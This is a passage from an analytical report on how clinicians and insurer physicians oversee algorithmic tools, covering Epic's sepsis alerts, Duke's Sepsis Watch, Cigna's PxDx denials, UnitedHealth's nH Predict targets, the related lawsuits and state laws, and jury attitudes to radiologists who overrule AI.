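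The design-and-training account is mainly about *c*, and the institutional account is mainly about *n*. Because the formula multiplies them, each improvement helps more when the other has also been made. If better training raised *c* from one third to two thirds, it would stop an extra 0.25 wrong drafts a day for a doctor with 30 minutes and 0.67 for a doctor with 80. Extra time helps more than training in this example, but training would help more if the doctor already had time for 35 drafts.

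She could also split her 30 minutes equally, giving each draft 45 seconds. That would be better if a quick look catches most false statements, but worse if the dangerous errors are omissions that take the full two minutes to find. Or she could choose her 15 drafts by risk, checking a reply about chest pain before one about a parking permit. Software could help her sort them, as long as it did not mistake serious cases for minor ones, such as the child's ketoacidosis for a stomach bug.

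Giving her the other 50 minutes would eliminate most of the promised saving. At the Dutch hospital's median of 157 seconds per reply, writing 40 replies from scratch would take about 105 minutes. Drafts that take 80 minutes to check therefore save at most 25 minutes, and less if she has to correct any. The hospital saves 75 minutes only if she leaves 25 drafts unread. If it also required an attestation for each reply, 25 of the day's 40 attestations would be false.

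## Sepsis alerts on hospital wards

A sepsis alert interrupts whatever a nurse or doctor is doing. Sepsis is an extreme reaction to an infection, and it can make the organs fail. *The Human Body is a Black Box* (Sendak, Futoma and colleagues, 2019) describes it as the leading cause of death among patients in US hospitals. Early treatment saves lives, but doctors don't agree on a single definition of sepsis, and experts who review the same cases often disagree about who has it.

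### How a score becomes an alert

The best-known sepsis software comes from Epic Systems, whose electronic records cover about half of American patients. Its model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 and updates it every 15 minutes as new measurements and test results arrive. The hospital chooses a threshold, and a score above it sets off an alert. A lower threshold catches more cases but causes more false alarms.

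In the simplest arrangement, the alert appears on the screen of the patient's nurse or doctor, and the nurse may have a hospital protocol to follow. Other hospitals send alerts to a dedicated team. AHRQ, the US agency for research on health care quality, describes one at WellSpan, where experienced nurses work remotely around the clock. A nurse there evaluates each alert, then contacts the patient's own doctor or nurse with a recommendation. The remote nurses cannot see the patient, but they have time set aside for checking alerts, while a bedside nurse has several other patients to care for.

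### The Epic sepsis model

Epic released its first sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of the model on 38,455 hospital stays, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. At the threshold they examined, it raised alerts in 6,971 stays (18%) but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases (67%). The 843 sepsis cases it caught made up about 12% of the flagged stays.

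The model flagged 843 patients with sepsis, most of whom received antibiotics promptly. Only 183 did not, or one for every 38 hospital stays with an alert.

Epic disputed the study, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the Michigan researchers replied that Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a different definition of when sepsis begins. Epic had relied on billing codes, which he considered too imprecise to matter to hospitals or patients.

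According to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), a later study found that the model could not tell high-risk from low-risk patients before their treatment began. Its inputs included antibiotics, so the score could rise because a doctor already suspected an infection. A doctor who took the alert as a second opinion might have been seeing a result of her own suspicion.

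In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis model that hospitals can tune to their own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems. In each system, they set the threshold so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases. The AUC in the table below is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing would give 0.5.

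| Health system | Visits with sepsis | AUC | False alarms among visits without sepsis | Flagged visits with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 17% | 13% |
| Oregon | 6.4% | 0.85 | 12% | 26% |
| Emory | 3.5% | 0.90 | 6% | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 4% | 20% |

The old version did worse on the same patients at every health system. Its AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, and only 7% to 14% of the visits it flagged involved sepsis. The new version's correct alerts typically came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before clinicians showed signs of suspecting sepsis, depending on the health system. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, while more than 100 organisations still used the old one.

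These results may slightly overstate how well the new version performs. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if clinicians had ordered cultures and antibiotics, and the alerts may have prompted some of those orders. The study also did not measure whether fewer patients died. Epic told Scientific American, for *AI enters the exam room*, that studies in clinical settings had found better outcomes with its model.

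### Why most alerts are false

The model separated patients best at MetroHealth, a hospital in Cleveland, yet four in five of its alarms there were false. The reason is that sepsis is uncommon. Let *p* be the share of patients with sepsis, *d* the share of those patients whom the model detects, and *f* the share of other patients whom it wrongly flags. Then

share of alerts that are true = *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

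In 10,000 visits to MetroHealth, 180 patients (1.8%) have sepsis. The model detects 60% of them, or 108, and wrongly flags 4% of the 9,820 patients without sepsis, or about 393. Only 108 of the 501 flagged patients, or 22%, have sepsis. (Wong and colleagues' unrounded data give 20%.) If 10% of patients had sepsis, the same model would correctly flag 600 patients and wrongly flag 360, so most alerts would be correct.

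Counting each patient once can understate how many false alarms nurses encounter, because the model keeps producing new scores for the same patient. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, ran the new version silently on 31,951 stays at three hospitals near Boston. Counting each patient once, they found six false alerts for every true one. When they assessed the scores hour by hour, checking whether sepsis followed within eight hours, they found 24 false alerts for every true one. Local tuning, which they did not use, would probably have improved the model's performance.

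*Alert fatigue* is the tendency to ignore or dismiss alerts after too many of them have proved useless. It is close to the opposite of automation bias. Before Duke University's hospital developed its own sepsis tool, it used a pop-up that appeared more than 100 times a day for some high-risk patients. Staff cancelled 86% of the notifications. Most of those cancellations may have been correct, but a nurse who cancels alerts by habit can miss a true alarm.

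The design-and-training account attributes alert fatigue to poor alerts, which lead staff to expect false alarms. On the institutional account, staff also lack the time to investigate. If a proper check takes ten minutes and there are five alerts for each true case, a nurse spends 50 minutes to find one patient with sepsis. With 25 alerts per case, she spends more than four hours. *When AI Becomes Extra Work* (Modi, 2026), a perspective article, cites research in which clinicians who received more alerts reported heavier workloads and more emotional exhaustion, even when the alerts had become more accurate. If so, more accurate alerts will not cure alert fatigue unless there are also fewer of them.

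Hospitals can reduce the number of alerts by muting further ones for a patient after the first. Wong and colleagues recommend this, having found that muting for eight hours cut the number substantially. But when Tuttle and colleagues simulated the same rule, the AUC of the hourly scores fell from 0.62 to 0.53, barely better than guessing. Patients who later develop sepsis often set off false alarms early in their stay, and the muting that follows can suppress the correct alert.

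### Nurses on the telephone at Duke

After its experience with pop-ups, Duke built Sepsis Watch, a deep-learning system that went live in its emergency department in November 2018. Sendak and colleagues, who developed it, describe how it works. Every hour, the model estimates each patient's risk of sepsis. A rapid response nurse elsewhere in the hospital monitors the results on an iPad. If a patient's risk is above 60%, the nurse phones the patient's emergency doctor, who decides whether to treat. If the doctor does, the nurse uses the app to track the treatment until it is complete.

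Only 20% of the alerts at this threshold were true, the same share as for Epic's new version at MetroHealth. The comparison is rough because the two teams defined and counted cases differently, but it suggests that Duke did not avoid alert fatigue simply by having a much more accurate alarm. Duke moved the false alarms from the emergency doctors' screens to nurses whose job already included watching for patients in trouble.

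Duke's team also did not explain individual patients' scores, because nobody could reliably say why the model gave them. They gave staff a one-page sheet on what the model was for and where not to use it, and trained the nurses individually. A committee met monthly to deal with complaints and change the procedure. The team discussed turning the system off if care did not improve.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish and her colleague Elizabeth Anne Watkins studied the project for two years. In *Repairing Innovation*, they argue that a new AI system breaks existing working relationships, and that somebody has to mend them before the system can work. They call this mending *repair work*, and at Duke the rapid response nurses did most of it.

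Nurses do not usually call senior doctors they have never met to suggest a diagnosis. *How an AI tool for fighting hospital deaths actually worked* (Hao, 2023) quotes one nurse who remembered thinking, "Are you kidding me?" Some emergency doctors found the calls a nuisance because they were more concerned with broken bones and psychiatric crises than with sepsis. According to Data & Society's *Disruption and Repair*, the nurses learned the doctors' schedules and asked how they were doing to judge their mood. They also began reading each patient's record before calling so that they could answer questions, which nobody had planned.

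When doctors asked why the AI had flagged a patient, nurses could not always explain. "I wouldn't have a good answer because it's based on an algorithm," Dina Sarro, a nurse, told WIRED in *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It*.

Elish and Watkins think hospitals undervalue this work. The work can also involve compromises that affect patients. Hao reports that the nurses decided to make one call a day about several patients, when the doctors were least busy. Yet Sendak and colleagues found that sepsis began on average about two hours after admission. If the nurses kept strictly to one call a day, they spared the doctors some irritation but must have delayed some of the warnings.

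Duke made it easy for doctors to reject an alert over the telephone, and because four in five alerts were false, doing so was a routine part of the job. Nurses could not reject alerts themselves, since they could not diagnose or treat sepsis independently. The app kept a patient on the list until the nurse had spoken to the doctor, so even a nurse who had read the record and thought the alert was wrong had to call.

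Hospital managers believed that Sepsis Watch had greatly improved care. Royer (2020), in a summary of *Repairing Innovation*, reports that Elish and Watkins wondered whether the nurses' calls had helped by reminding doctors about sepsis, regardless of what the model contributed. Duke's clinicians had thought from the start that most failures came from poor follow-up, not late detection, and a nurse who tracks each treatment might improve follow-up even with a much simpler alarm. A hospital could test this by having nurses make the same calls about patients chosen by a basic checklist of vital signs. Duke changed the model, display, staffing and procedure together, so its experience cannot separate the model's effect from that of the calls.

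### When a nurse refuses

Elsewhere, an alert can lead to a treatment order before a doctor has seen the patient. Adam Hart, a nurse in Henderson, Nevada, described such a case to Scientific American. An elderly woman arrived in the emergency department with dangerously low blood pressure, and the hospital's AI system flagged possible sepsis. The charge nurse, who was running the shift, followed the protocol and told Hart to start intravenous fluids. He had noticed a dialysis catheter below the woman's collarbone, which meant her kidneys were failing and the fluid might end up in her lungs. The charge nurse told him to go ahead because of the alert, but Hart refused. A doctor who overheard the argument ordered a drug to raise the patient's blood pressure instead.

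This is Hart's own account. The hospital would not comment on the case but told the magazine that AI "supports, not supersedes" the judgement of its staff.

The model may well have been right, since a patient with very low blood pressure could easily have sepsis. The mistake was giving the standard treatment to someone whose kidneys could not cope with it, so even a perfectly accurate model might have led to the same order. Of the four conditions for an effective check, Hart clearly had the knowledge, but he lacked recognised authority until a doctor happened to give it to him.

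Other nurses object to the time alerts take. Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse at a Kaiser Permanente hospital in California, estimates that half of the alerts from its central monitoring team are false. Hospital policy requires bedside staff to evaluate every one, which takes them away from patients they already know to be in danger. Kaiser replied that it tests its tools rigorously and leaves decisions to the care team. Both statements could be true, since nurses may be free to reject an alert once they have checked it.

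The paperwork can also discourage clinicians from disagreeing with AI. Modi writes that some hospitals monitor how often clinicians override AI, and that clinicians in some organisations feel they must explain more when they depart from its advice than when they follow it. Fear of legal blame may add to the pressure.

Nurses sometimes manage to challenge a whole system. At UC Davis Health in California, Melissa Beebe, a nurse and union representative, used a contract provision to demand a formal discussion before the hospital introduced BioButton, a chest sensor that raised alerts about vital signs. She said managers had few clear answers about how quickly nurses should respond. The hospital dropped the device after a pilot of about a year, saying the alerts had no clear advantage over its existing monitoring. This explanation does not show that Beebe's objections affected the decision.

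### Why hospitals want a standard response

Hospitals have good reasons to use protocols for sepsis alerts rather than leave every response to individual judgement. Patients with sepsis can deteriorate within hours, and a nurse who has just seen four false alarms may be slow to believe the fifth. A protocol also ensures that treatment does not depend on which nurse is on duty.

The US government also presses hospitals to follow a standard sepsis protocol called SEP-1. Since 2015, it has required them to report how often they comply, and it publishes assessments of their quality. The protocol involves dozens of steps within six hours of detection. Sendak and colleagues cite evidence that the recommended treatment improves outcomes. Infection Control Today (2026) reports that Goshen Health raised adherence by 11% in the first 15 months of a new sepsis process. Average stays for patients in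 septic shock, the most dangerous form of sepsis, fell by nearly three days with no associated rise in deaths. This before-and-after comparison does not show how much the alerts contributed. Goshen also had to keep adjusting the alerts to maintain clinicians' trust.

Some hospitals have tried to persuade sceptical staff instead of instructing them. University of Utah Health describes a surgeon who had spent a decade teaching trainees to order fewer tests and disliked a sepsis protocol that required more. The hospital temporarily displayed the warning score without acting on it, so that doctors could see how often it was wrong. The score used simple rules rather than machine learning, but a hospital could introduce an AI model the same way.

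A hospital can also require an assessment without requiring a treatment. Someone would have to examine every flagged patient promptly, but a nurse who saw a reason to withhold fluids could wait for a doctor's decision. This rule keeps most of the benefit of speed if a doctor is available quickly. At night on an understaffed ward, the nurse may have to choose between a doubtful treatment and a long wait.

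### Contracts that protect nurses' judgement

Some nurses have won limits on AI through their unions. In January 2026, about 15,000 New York nurses went on strike for safer staffing and workplace protections. Those at the Montefiore hospital in the Bronx returned after 41 days with a contract that bars the hospital from requiring AI that overrides reasonable clinical decisions, according to The Rupture Brief's *Montefiore Nurses File a Second Grievance Over Jobs Sent to Datavant* (2026). The contract also requires the hospital to meet with the union if AI reduces staffing or undermines patient care. Nurses at Allegheny General Hospital in Pittsburgh won AI guardrails in a new contract, according to the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette's *Pittsburgh nurses win AI guiderails as use of the technology soars* (2026).

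The Montefiore clause would give a nurse in Hart's position something to cite when she refused an order. But it would not immediately settle whether her decision was "reasonable", and a formal complaint might take months. She would still need someone senior on the shift to agree with her. A contract also covers only certain nurses, so those without a union would need a law or a hospital policy for the same protection.

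An early dispute at Montefiore, though not about overriding alerts, suggests that a clause restricting AI is also hard to enforce if the hospital cannot say whether a product contains any. The union has filed grievances over 12 nurses who lost office jobs checking that insurers would pay for patients' treatment, and it blames a contract with the technology company Datavant. A hospital spokesperson called Datavant's tool a nonclinical program for paperwork, and executives say they do not know exactly which technology the company uses.

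Much of the public case for such clauses comes from unions, their members and advocacy groups. *AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026), a report from the AI Now Institute, opens with a fictional nurse, a composite of real nurses' experiences, who cannot find anyone able to override the scheduling software. In The Markup's *Kaiser nurses say surveillance of them is undermining healthcare* (2026), call-centre nurses say their employer's monitoring and AI tools put speed and savings before safety. Such accounts show what nurses object to, but they cannot show how common the problems are.

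Independent research strongly supports the complaint about false alarms. Wong and colleagues found that between 74% and 87% of the visits flagged by Epic's new model did not involve sepsis. This is worse than Mitchell's estimate for the different system at his hospital. But validation studies like theirs do not examine what happens to a nurse who disagrees with an alert. To find out, a hospital would have to record each refusal, who overruled it and what happened to the patient, and give outside researchers access to the records.

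### What better software could fix

A better model would reduce false alarms, as Epic's second version did. But for half of MetroHealth's alerts to be correct while the model caught the same share of sepsis cases, its false-alarm rate would have to fall from 4% to about 1.1%. Until then, someone has to check several patients without sepsis for each one who has it, and the hospital decides whether that person has the time.

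Some of the model's apparent failures are partly due to staffing. Epic's new version cannot give a reliable score in the first hour without a blood count. At Michigan, 30% of patients with sepsis met the criteria for it before the model had a usable score. Faster blood tests would help some of these patients, but only if the hospital had staff to draw the blood and run the tests.

Suchi Saria, a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins University, wants alerts to show which signals triggered them. With that information, Sarro could have told the doctors what had triggered an alert, and they might have dismissed false alarms faster, but she still would not have had the authority to dismiss one herself.

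The software could have shown a warning about dialysis beside the fluid order for Hart's patient. Hart already knew about the catheter, so the warning could have helped only by persuading the charge nurse. A rule letting any nurse pause the treatment until a doctor had seen the patient would have worked even if the charge nurse remained unconvinced.

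## Doctors who sign insurance denials

Doctors who work for American health insurers can question a computer's proposal without another doctor's backing, which a nurse who doubts a sepsis alert may need, because reviewing the proposal is their job. They carry out *medical-necessity review*, in which an insurer decides whether a patient needs a treatment and therefore whether the plan will pay. The review can happen before the treatment (*prior authorisation*), during it, or after the bill arrives. Nurses or software can often approve payment, but in many states a physician employed by the insurer, usually called a medical director, must review any refusal on medical grounds.

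The physician's review is supposed to protect the patient, but the reviewer has usually never met the patient and works for the company that saves money by denying claims. She works at a desk, without the emergencies that rush hospital staff, so if she has no time to think, the cause is probably how her employer has organised the work.

Some of the software in these disputes is not strictly clinical AI, because it applies a fixed list and makes no inferences. It is still relevant to human control, since a doctor can approve a simple list's output as carelessly as a neural network's.

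### Cigna's list

Cigna covers or administers health plans for 18 million people. In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum described how it handles bills for certain tests and treatments, most of which cost a few hundred dollars. A team under Alan Muney, a former paediatrician, had listed the diagnoses that Cigna would accept for each procedure. Cigna calls the system PxDx, for "procedure-to-diagnosis". Software compares each bill with the list and marks mismatches for denial. A medical director then signs the denials in batches. Former Cigna doctors said they never opened the patients' files, and one said it took "all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time".

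According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors denied over 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. At five minutes per claim, the same denials would have taken 25,000 hours, which is two months of full-time work for about 70 doctors. One medical director denied 121,000 claims in that period. Cigna sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard of how many cases they had cleared.

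Nick van Terheyden, a physician, had persistent bone pain. His doctor suspected a lack of vitamin D, and a blood test confirmed it, but Cigna refused to pay the $350 bill. When he appealed, another Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency, although documenting one would probably have required a test. Seven months after the test, an independent reviewer judged it necessary and Cigna paid. The failed appeal suggests that a doctor can consult a patient's records and still not make a sensible decision.

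In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing in which both parties summarise their cases, Cigna says PxDx speeds up payment for covered services. It says doubtful claims go to medical directors, who look at the procedure, the diagnosis code and the coverage policy before they approve a denial, and it calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate. Cigna also told ProPublica that PxDx does not deny anyone care, because patients have already had the treatment. That is true of the treatment being billed, but a patient who gets an unexpected bill may avoid the next test.

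PxDx gave some managers at Cigna a lot of control. Those who wrote the list could predict what it would do, and the company estimated the effects before adding a procedure. In 2014 it calculated that listing a test for nerve damage would produce more than 17,800 new denials a year and save about $2.4 million. These managers might have had meaningful human control over the system under Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's looser account. But if the former doctors are right, the medical directors added nothing to that control, and a patient's own reasons for needing a test could not affect the first decision.

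### UnitedHealth's predicted discharge dates

Medicare is the US government's health insurance for people over 65 and some younger people with disabilities. More than 31 million members receive it through private Medicare Advantage plans, and UnitedHealth Group is the largest provider of these. Its subsidiary naviHealth manages rehabilitation in nursing homes after a hospital stay. (Becker’s Payer Issues' *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case* reports that the subsidiary became Home & Community Care in 2024.)

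The company's software, nH Predict, compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical abilities with records of six million earlier patients. It then estimates how long the patient will stay and when they can leave. Casey Ross and Bob Herman investigated its use for the health news outlet STAT in a 2023 series, reprinted in full on The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page.

UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes the official procedure. About 2,000 care coordinators (nurses, therapists and other licensed professionals) follow patients' progress. They may approve further care but not deny it. If a coordinator cannot establish that the care is necessary, the case goes to one of about 122 medical directors, who apply Medicare's criteria to the individual patient. UnitedHealth says the directors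 do not rely on nH Predict, and that coordinators use it to plan discharges and help schedule reviews.

STAT obtained internal documents showing that coordinators also had targets. In 2022, they had to keep their patients' total time in nursing homes within 3% of nH Predict's estimates. In 2023, the margin fell to less than 1%. If the software estimated a total of 100 days for ten patients, they could stay 101 days at most. If one of them needed five extra days of intravenous antibiotics, the other nine would have to stay a combined four days less than estimated.

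Former employees said that missing the target could lead to discipline or dismissal. Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist, said naviHealth fired her partly for missing it. The company replied that the target was based on company-wide data and that managers did not apply it to individual patients or judge staff on it alone.

Whether such a target is reasonable depends heavily on the size of the group. Suppose nH Predict's estimates have a mean of 17 days and are right on average, but individual stays differ from them with a standard deviation of about 8 days. Over *n* patients, the average difference will vary by chance with a standard deviation of 8/√*n* days. The 1% target allows an average overrun of 0.17 days.

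| Patients counted | Chance variation in the average | Chance of missing the target if everyone stays as long as they need |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (one coordinator) | 0.8 days | 42% |
| 10,000 (a large part of the company) | 0.08 days | 2% |

With these invented figures, a 1% margin would be a sensible check on the software's accuracy across the company but a very poor measure of one coordinator's work. The documents listed the target among an individual employee's goals for 2023.

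A target like this also makes the software's accuracy hard to judge. If staff try to end stays on the predicted date, the predictions will look accurate even when patients needed longer.

### Who reads the record

UnitedHealth's description and STAT's findings could both be largely true. A medical director might never look at nH Predict's estimate, but the estimate could still influence which patients she reviews and when. A coordinator close to missing her target has a reason to refer a patient for possible denial when she would otherwise have approved more care.

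Some employees told STAT that the medical directors, who might have corrected bad referrals, introduced errors instead. In 2021, coordinators complained that physicians had ended coverage for patients the coordinators had clearly marked as not ready to leave, including some on intravenous antibiotics. A supervisor answered that one physician "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". A senior manager told STAT that the company was unaware of these complaints and that it trained physicians to read every document in a case.

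Requiring a physician's decision can work against patients. Until November 2023, naviHealth barred frontline staff from approving rehabilitation for most people who lived permanently in nursing homes. Staff had to send those requests to a physician. One current and one former employee said the physicians usually refused them. The company said that it had sent complex cases to physicians and that it did not know its denial rates.

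STAT's evidence is strongest on whether the targets existed, which the company did not dispute. Its evidence on how often managers punished people for missing them is weaker because it depends on a few former employees, most of them anonymous. naviHealth also had a legitimate problem to solve, since nursing homes had long made money by keeping patients longer than necessary, and many patients would rather be at home.

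### Better screens and more training

The coordinators who complained about the antibiotics had already noticed and reported what they believed was an error. A clearer display of nH Predict's uncertainty would not have given them the power to extend the stay. It might have helped a physician who trusted the estimate too much, but only if she read the case.

The medical directors did not obviously lack training either. UnitedHealth says new ones receive eight to twelve weeks, far more than the 20-hour course in the Pakistani experiments. But the content of training also matters. According to STAT, managers questioned whether coordinators who repeatedly sought longer stays needed retraining. Staff were told in one training document that if a nursing home thought a patient was unsafe to leave, they should point out that nH Predict had compared the patient with similar ones and ask, "Why would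 this patient be any different?" The company said the document was meant to draw out evidence from nursing homes. A course could instead teach coordinators to look for differences, but they would still be penalised under their targets for finding any.

A designer could make the PxDx software open the patient's file and wait 30 seconds before accepting a signature. The medical director who signed 121,000 denials in two months would then have needed about 1,000 hours to sign them. Cigna would have to hire more doctors, deny fewer claims or remove the delay. The change could therefore improve the review only if managers accepted the cost of more doctors or fewer denials.

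PxDx was attractive to Cigna largely because it made denials cheap. Former executives told ProPublica that an ordinary denial, which involves a nurse and a doctor, can cost a few hundred dollars to process, so Cigna had found it more economical to pay for cheap tests without checking. Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal. Suppose every denial of a $350 test were wrong, every appeal succeeded, and each appeal cost $300 to handle. Cigna would spend an average of $32.50 per claim (5% × $650), compared with $350 if it simply paid. Appeals alone would give it little financial reason to make the first decision more carefully.

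### What the courts have decided

Patients have sued both companies, and neither case has reached trial. The plans in the Cigna case promised that a medical director would decide whether care was necessary. Cigna argued that PxDx kept this promise because its doctors signed the denials. In the *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2025), a judge of the US District Court for the Eastern District of California ruled that letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button" conflicted with the plain language of the plan. He also wrote that doctors who spent 1.2 seconds on a request allegedly could not even oversee the algorithm.

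The ruling interprets the promise. The judge had to assume the patients' account was true, so he did not find that Cigna's doctors had worked this way. His only finding on the evidence was that PxDx had not processed the claims of three of the six plaintiffs, which favoured Cigna. He also dismissed the claim for unpaid benefits. Cigna may therefore have been entitled to refuse some of these bills and still have broken its promise about who would decide.

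By August 2026, two named plaintiffs remained. In a *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), the parties proposed 29 October as the date for the plaintiffs to ask to represent a larger class of patients.

In the UnitedHealth case, federal Medicare law overrode most of the patients' claims under state law. The surviving claims are that UnitedHealth broke its contracts, which said that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. In *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026), the patients argue that they overpaid for their insurance because they did not get the promised review. If they win on that theory, the court may have to decide how much human review was worth in dollars.

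The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) expressly left open whether nH Predict makes coverage decisions. It ordered UnitedHealth to hand over its AI Review Board's documents on the software and records of how the company evaluated, paid and disciplined coordinators and medical directors. It did not require the source code or the underlying data, so the patients' lawyers will learn much more about the incentives than about the algorithm. The documents could be a better test of the institutional account than interviews with former staff.

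According to a Senate report cited in the same order, UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after hospital stays more than doubled after the company began using naviHealth and nH Predict. The new software and the new management arrived together, so we can't tell from the increase which was responsible. Elkins (2026), in *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, gave the patients until 31 December 2026 to seek class status and expects the case to be ready for trial in December 2027.

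### Why reversal rates mislead

*No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026) responds to viral posts saying that UnitedHealth's software has a 90% error rate. That figure comes from the patients' complaint, which alleges that over 90% of *appealed* denials are reversed. The Hospitalist reports that, according to the complaint, only 0.2% of policyholders appeal.

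Patients who appeal probably have stronger cases than those who do not, or more help. Let *q* be the share of denials that patients appeal and *v* the share of those appeals that succeed. If appeals always reach the right answer, the share of all denials that are wrong lies between

*qv* (every unappealed denial was right) and *qv* + (1 − *q*) (every unappealed denial was wrong).

With *q* = 0.2% and *v* = 90%, the error rate could be anywhere from 0.18% to 99.98%. A second ProPublica article reports that patients appealed about one in five prior authorisation denials in Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans, and that about 80% of those appeals succeeded. The range is then 16% to 96%. Even the low end is a serious problem, because it means that about one in six denials was overturned, though some of these may have been reasonable until the patient's doctor sent more information.

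Appeal rates also differ too much between kinds of insurance for the rate in one to be used as an estimate for another. Ali Rogin of PBS News Hour cites federal data showing that customers appealed about 0.2% of 49 million denials in 2021, a hundredth of the rate in Cigna's Medicare plans.

A patient who wins an appeal may soon face another denial. Gloria Bent told STAT that she overturned two attempts to end her husband's rehabilitation after brain surgery. Statistics could count these as two successful appeals, but naviHealth issued a third denial a few days later, and it stood. Her husband went home with a fever and was soon back in hospital with meningitis.

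An independent audit would give a much better estimate. If outside doctors read the full records behind 400 randomly chosen denials, appealed or not, they could estimate the share that were wrong to within about five percentage points.

### Laws that require a doctor to decide

California law already allowed only a licensed physician or other competent professional to deny care as medically unnecessary, and Cigna argued that PxDx complied. SB 1120, in force since January 2025, also requires that professional to consider the treating clinician's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. It forbids insurers to let AI, algorithms or other software base a determination solely on data about groups of patients.

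Other states have followed. A 2025 Texas law forbids insurers' reviewers from using an automated system to make a denial "wholly or partly". Since mid-2026, Arizona has required a medical director to review each medical-necessity denial individually and exercise independent judgement, without relying solely on anyone else's recommendation.

PxDx, as the former doctors describe it, could not satisfy SB 1120, because they never saw the patient's history. But the law sets no minimum review time or maximum caseload. An insurer could show a doctor a short summary of the record, perhaps written by a language model, and ask for a signature ten seconds later. Regulators or a court would then have to decide whether she had "considered" the history. Without the insurer's logs, they would have little more evidence than a hospital has when a doctor attests that she read a clinical note.

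Strict enforcement might lead insurers to review fewer claims instead of reviewing them better. If denying a claim properly costs more than the test, an insurer has good reason to pay for the test, as Cigna once did. Patients would gain, though premiums might rise a little and insurers would pay for some unnecessary tests.

State laws also leave large gaps. They generally do not cover employers that pay for their workers' care themselves, and federal law overrides most state rules for Medicare Advantage, so SB 1120 would not have protected the patients whose stays nH Predict estimated. Their main safeguard is a federal rule in force since 2024. Medicare officials told STAT that the rule lets an insurer use software to predict the length of a stay, but not end coverage on the prediction alone. They said a qualified clinician must reassess the patient first. UnitedHealth says its medical directors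 already do this. The rule therefore does little about a target that influences which patients they reassess.

### Paying reviewers from the savings

Traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, has rarely required prior authorisation. In January 2026, it began WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction), a six-year trial in six states. Technology companies use AI to help review requests for a limited set of services that Medicare considers prone to waste or fraud, such as skin substitutes for wounds and certain operations for knee arthritis. The software may support an approval, but only a licensed clinician may refuse a request.

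Medicare pays each company a share of the spending that its reviews prevent, adjusted for measures of quality. A company therefore earns more when its clinicians deny more requests, up to the point where poor quality scores or audits cost it money. Traditional Medicare usually pays doctors and clinics for each service they provide, which gives them the opposite incentive, so leaving every decision to them would not be neutral either.

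Suppose a company receives 10% of the savings from refusals, and one of its clinicians is reviewing a request for a $10,000 operation. A refusal earns the company $1,000 if it stands. If auditors detect one wrongful refusal in 20 and take back the payment, the company still earns an average of $950 from each one. To make wrongful refusals unprofitable, the company would have to pay a penalty of more than $19,000 for each one detected, on top of returning the payment. Appeals and repeat requests would lower that figure, and audits that detected fewer wrongful refusals would raise it.

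The clinician may have a fixed salary and know nothing about the payment formula. At naviHealth, though, a target was enough to put pressure on coordinators. WISeR requires her decision, but her independence will depend on whether the company sets such targets, how many requests it gives her each day, and what happens to her if she approves more than her colleagues.

Medicare could instead pay a flat fee per review. That would remove the reward for refusing, but a company could earn more by having each clinician handle cases faster. Medicare would then need to check a random sample of approvals and refusals against the full records, and publish how long clinicians spent on those decisions.

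## Blame when a radiologist overrules the AI

A hospital radiologist has to think about malpractice suits when she disagrees with an AI, though she earns nothing by agreeing with it. If the AI flags a bleed on a brain scan and she wrongly reports the scan as normal, the patient's lawyer can tell a jury that the software found what she missed. Fear of such a case could make her examine flagged scans more carefully, or lead her to agree with the AI against her own judgement.

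### What mock jurors decided

In a study published in *NEJM AI* in 2025, Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues at Brown University tested how a jury might judge a radiologist sued by a patient. They recruited more than 1,300 members of the public, according to Garris (2025) in *Fault Lines*. Of these, 652 read about a lawsuit over a missed brain bleed, and 682 read about one over a missed lung cancer, in which the patient died. Participants then said whether the radiologist had met the duty of care, and the researchers counted a "no" as siding with the patient.

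Within each story, the researchers assigned people at random to five versions. One did not mention AI. In two, the AI had missed the abnormality as well, and in the other two it had found it. One version of each pair also gave an error rate for the AI. These are the shares who sided with the patient, as reported in AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*:

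| Version of the story | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed it, and 1% of its all-clears are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI found it, but 50% of its alarms are false | 48.8% | 73.1% |

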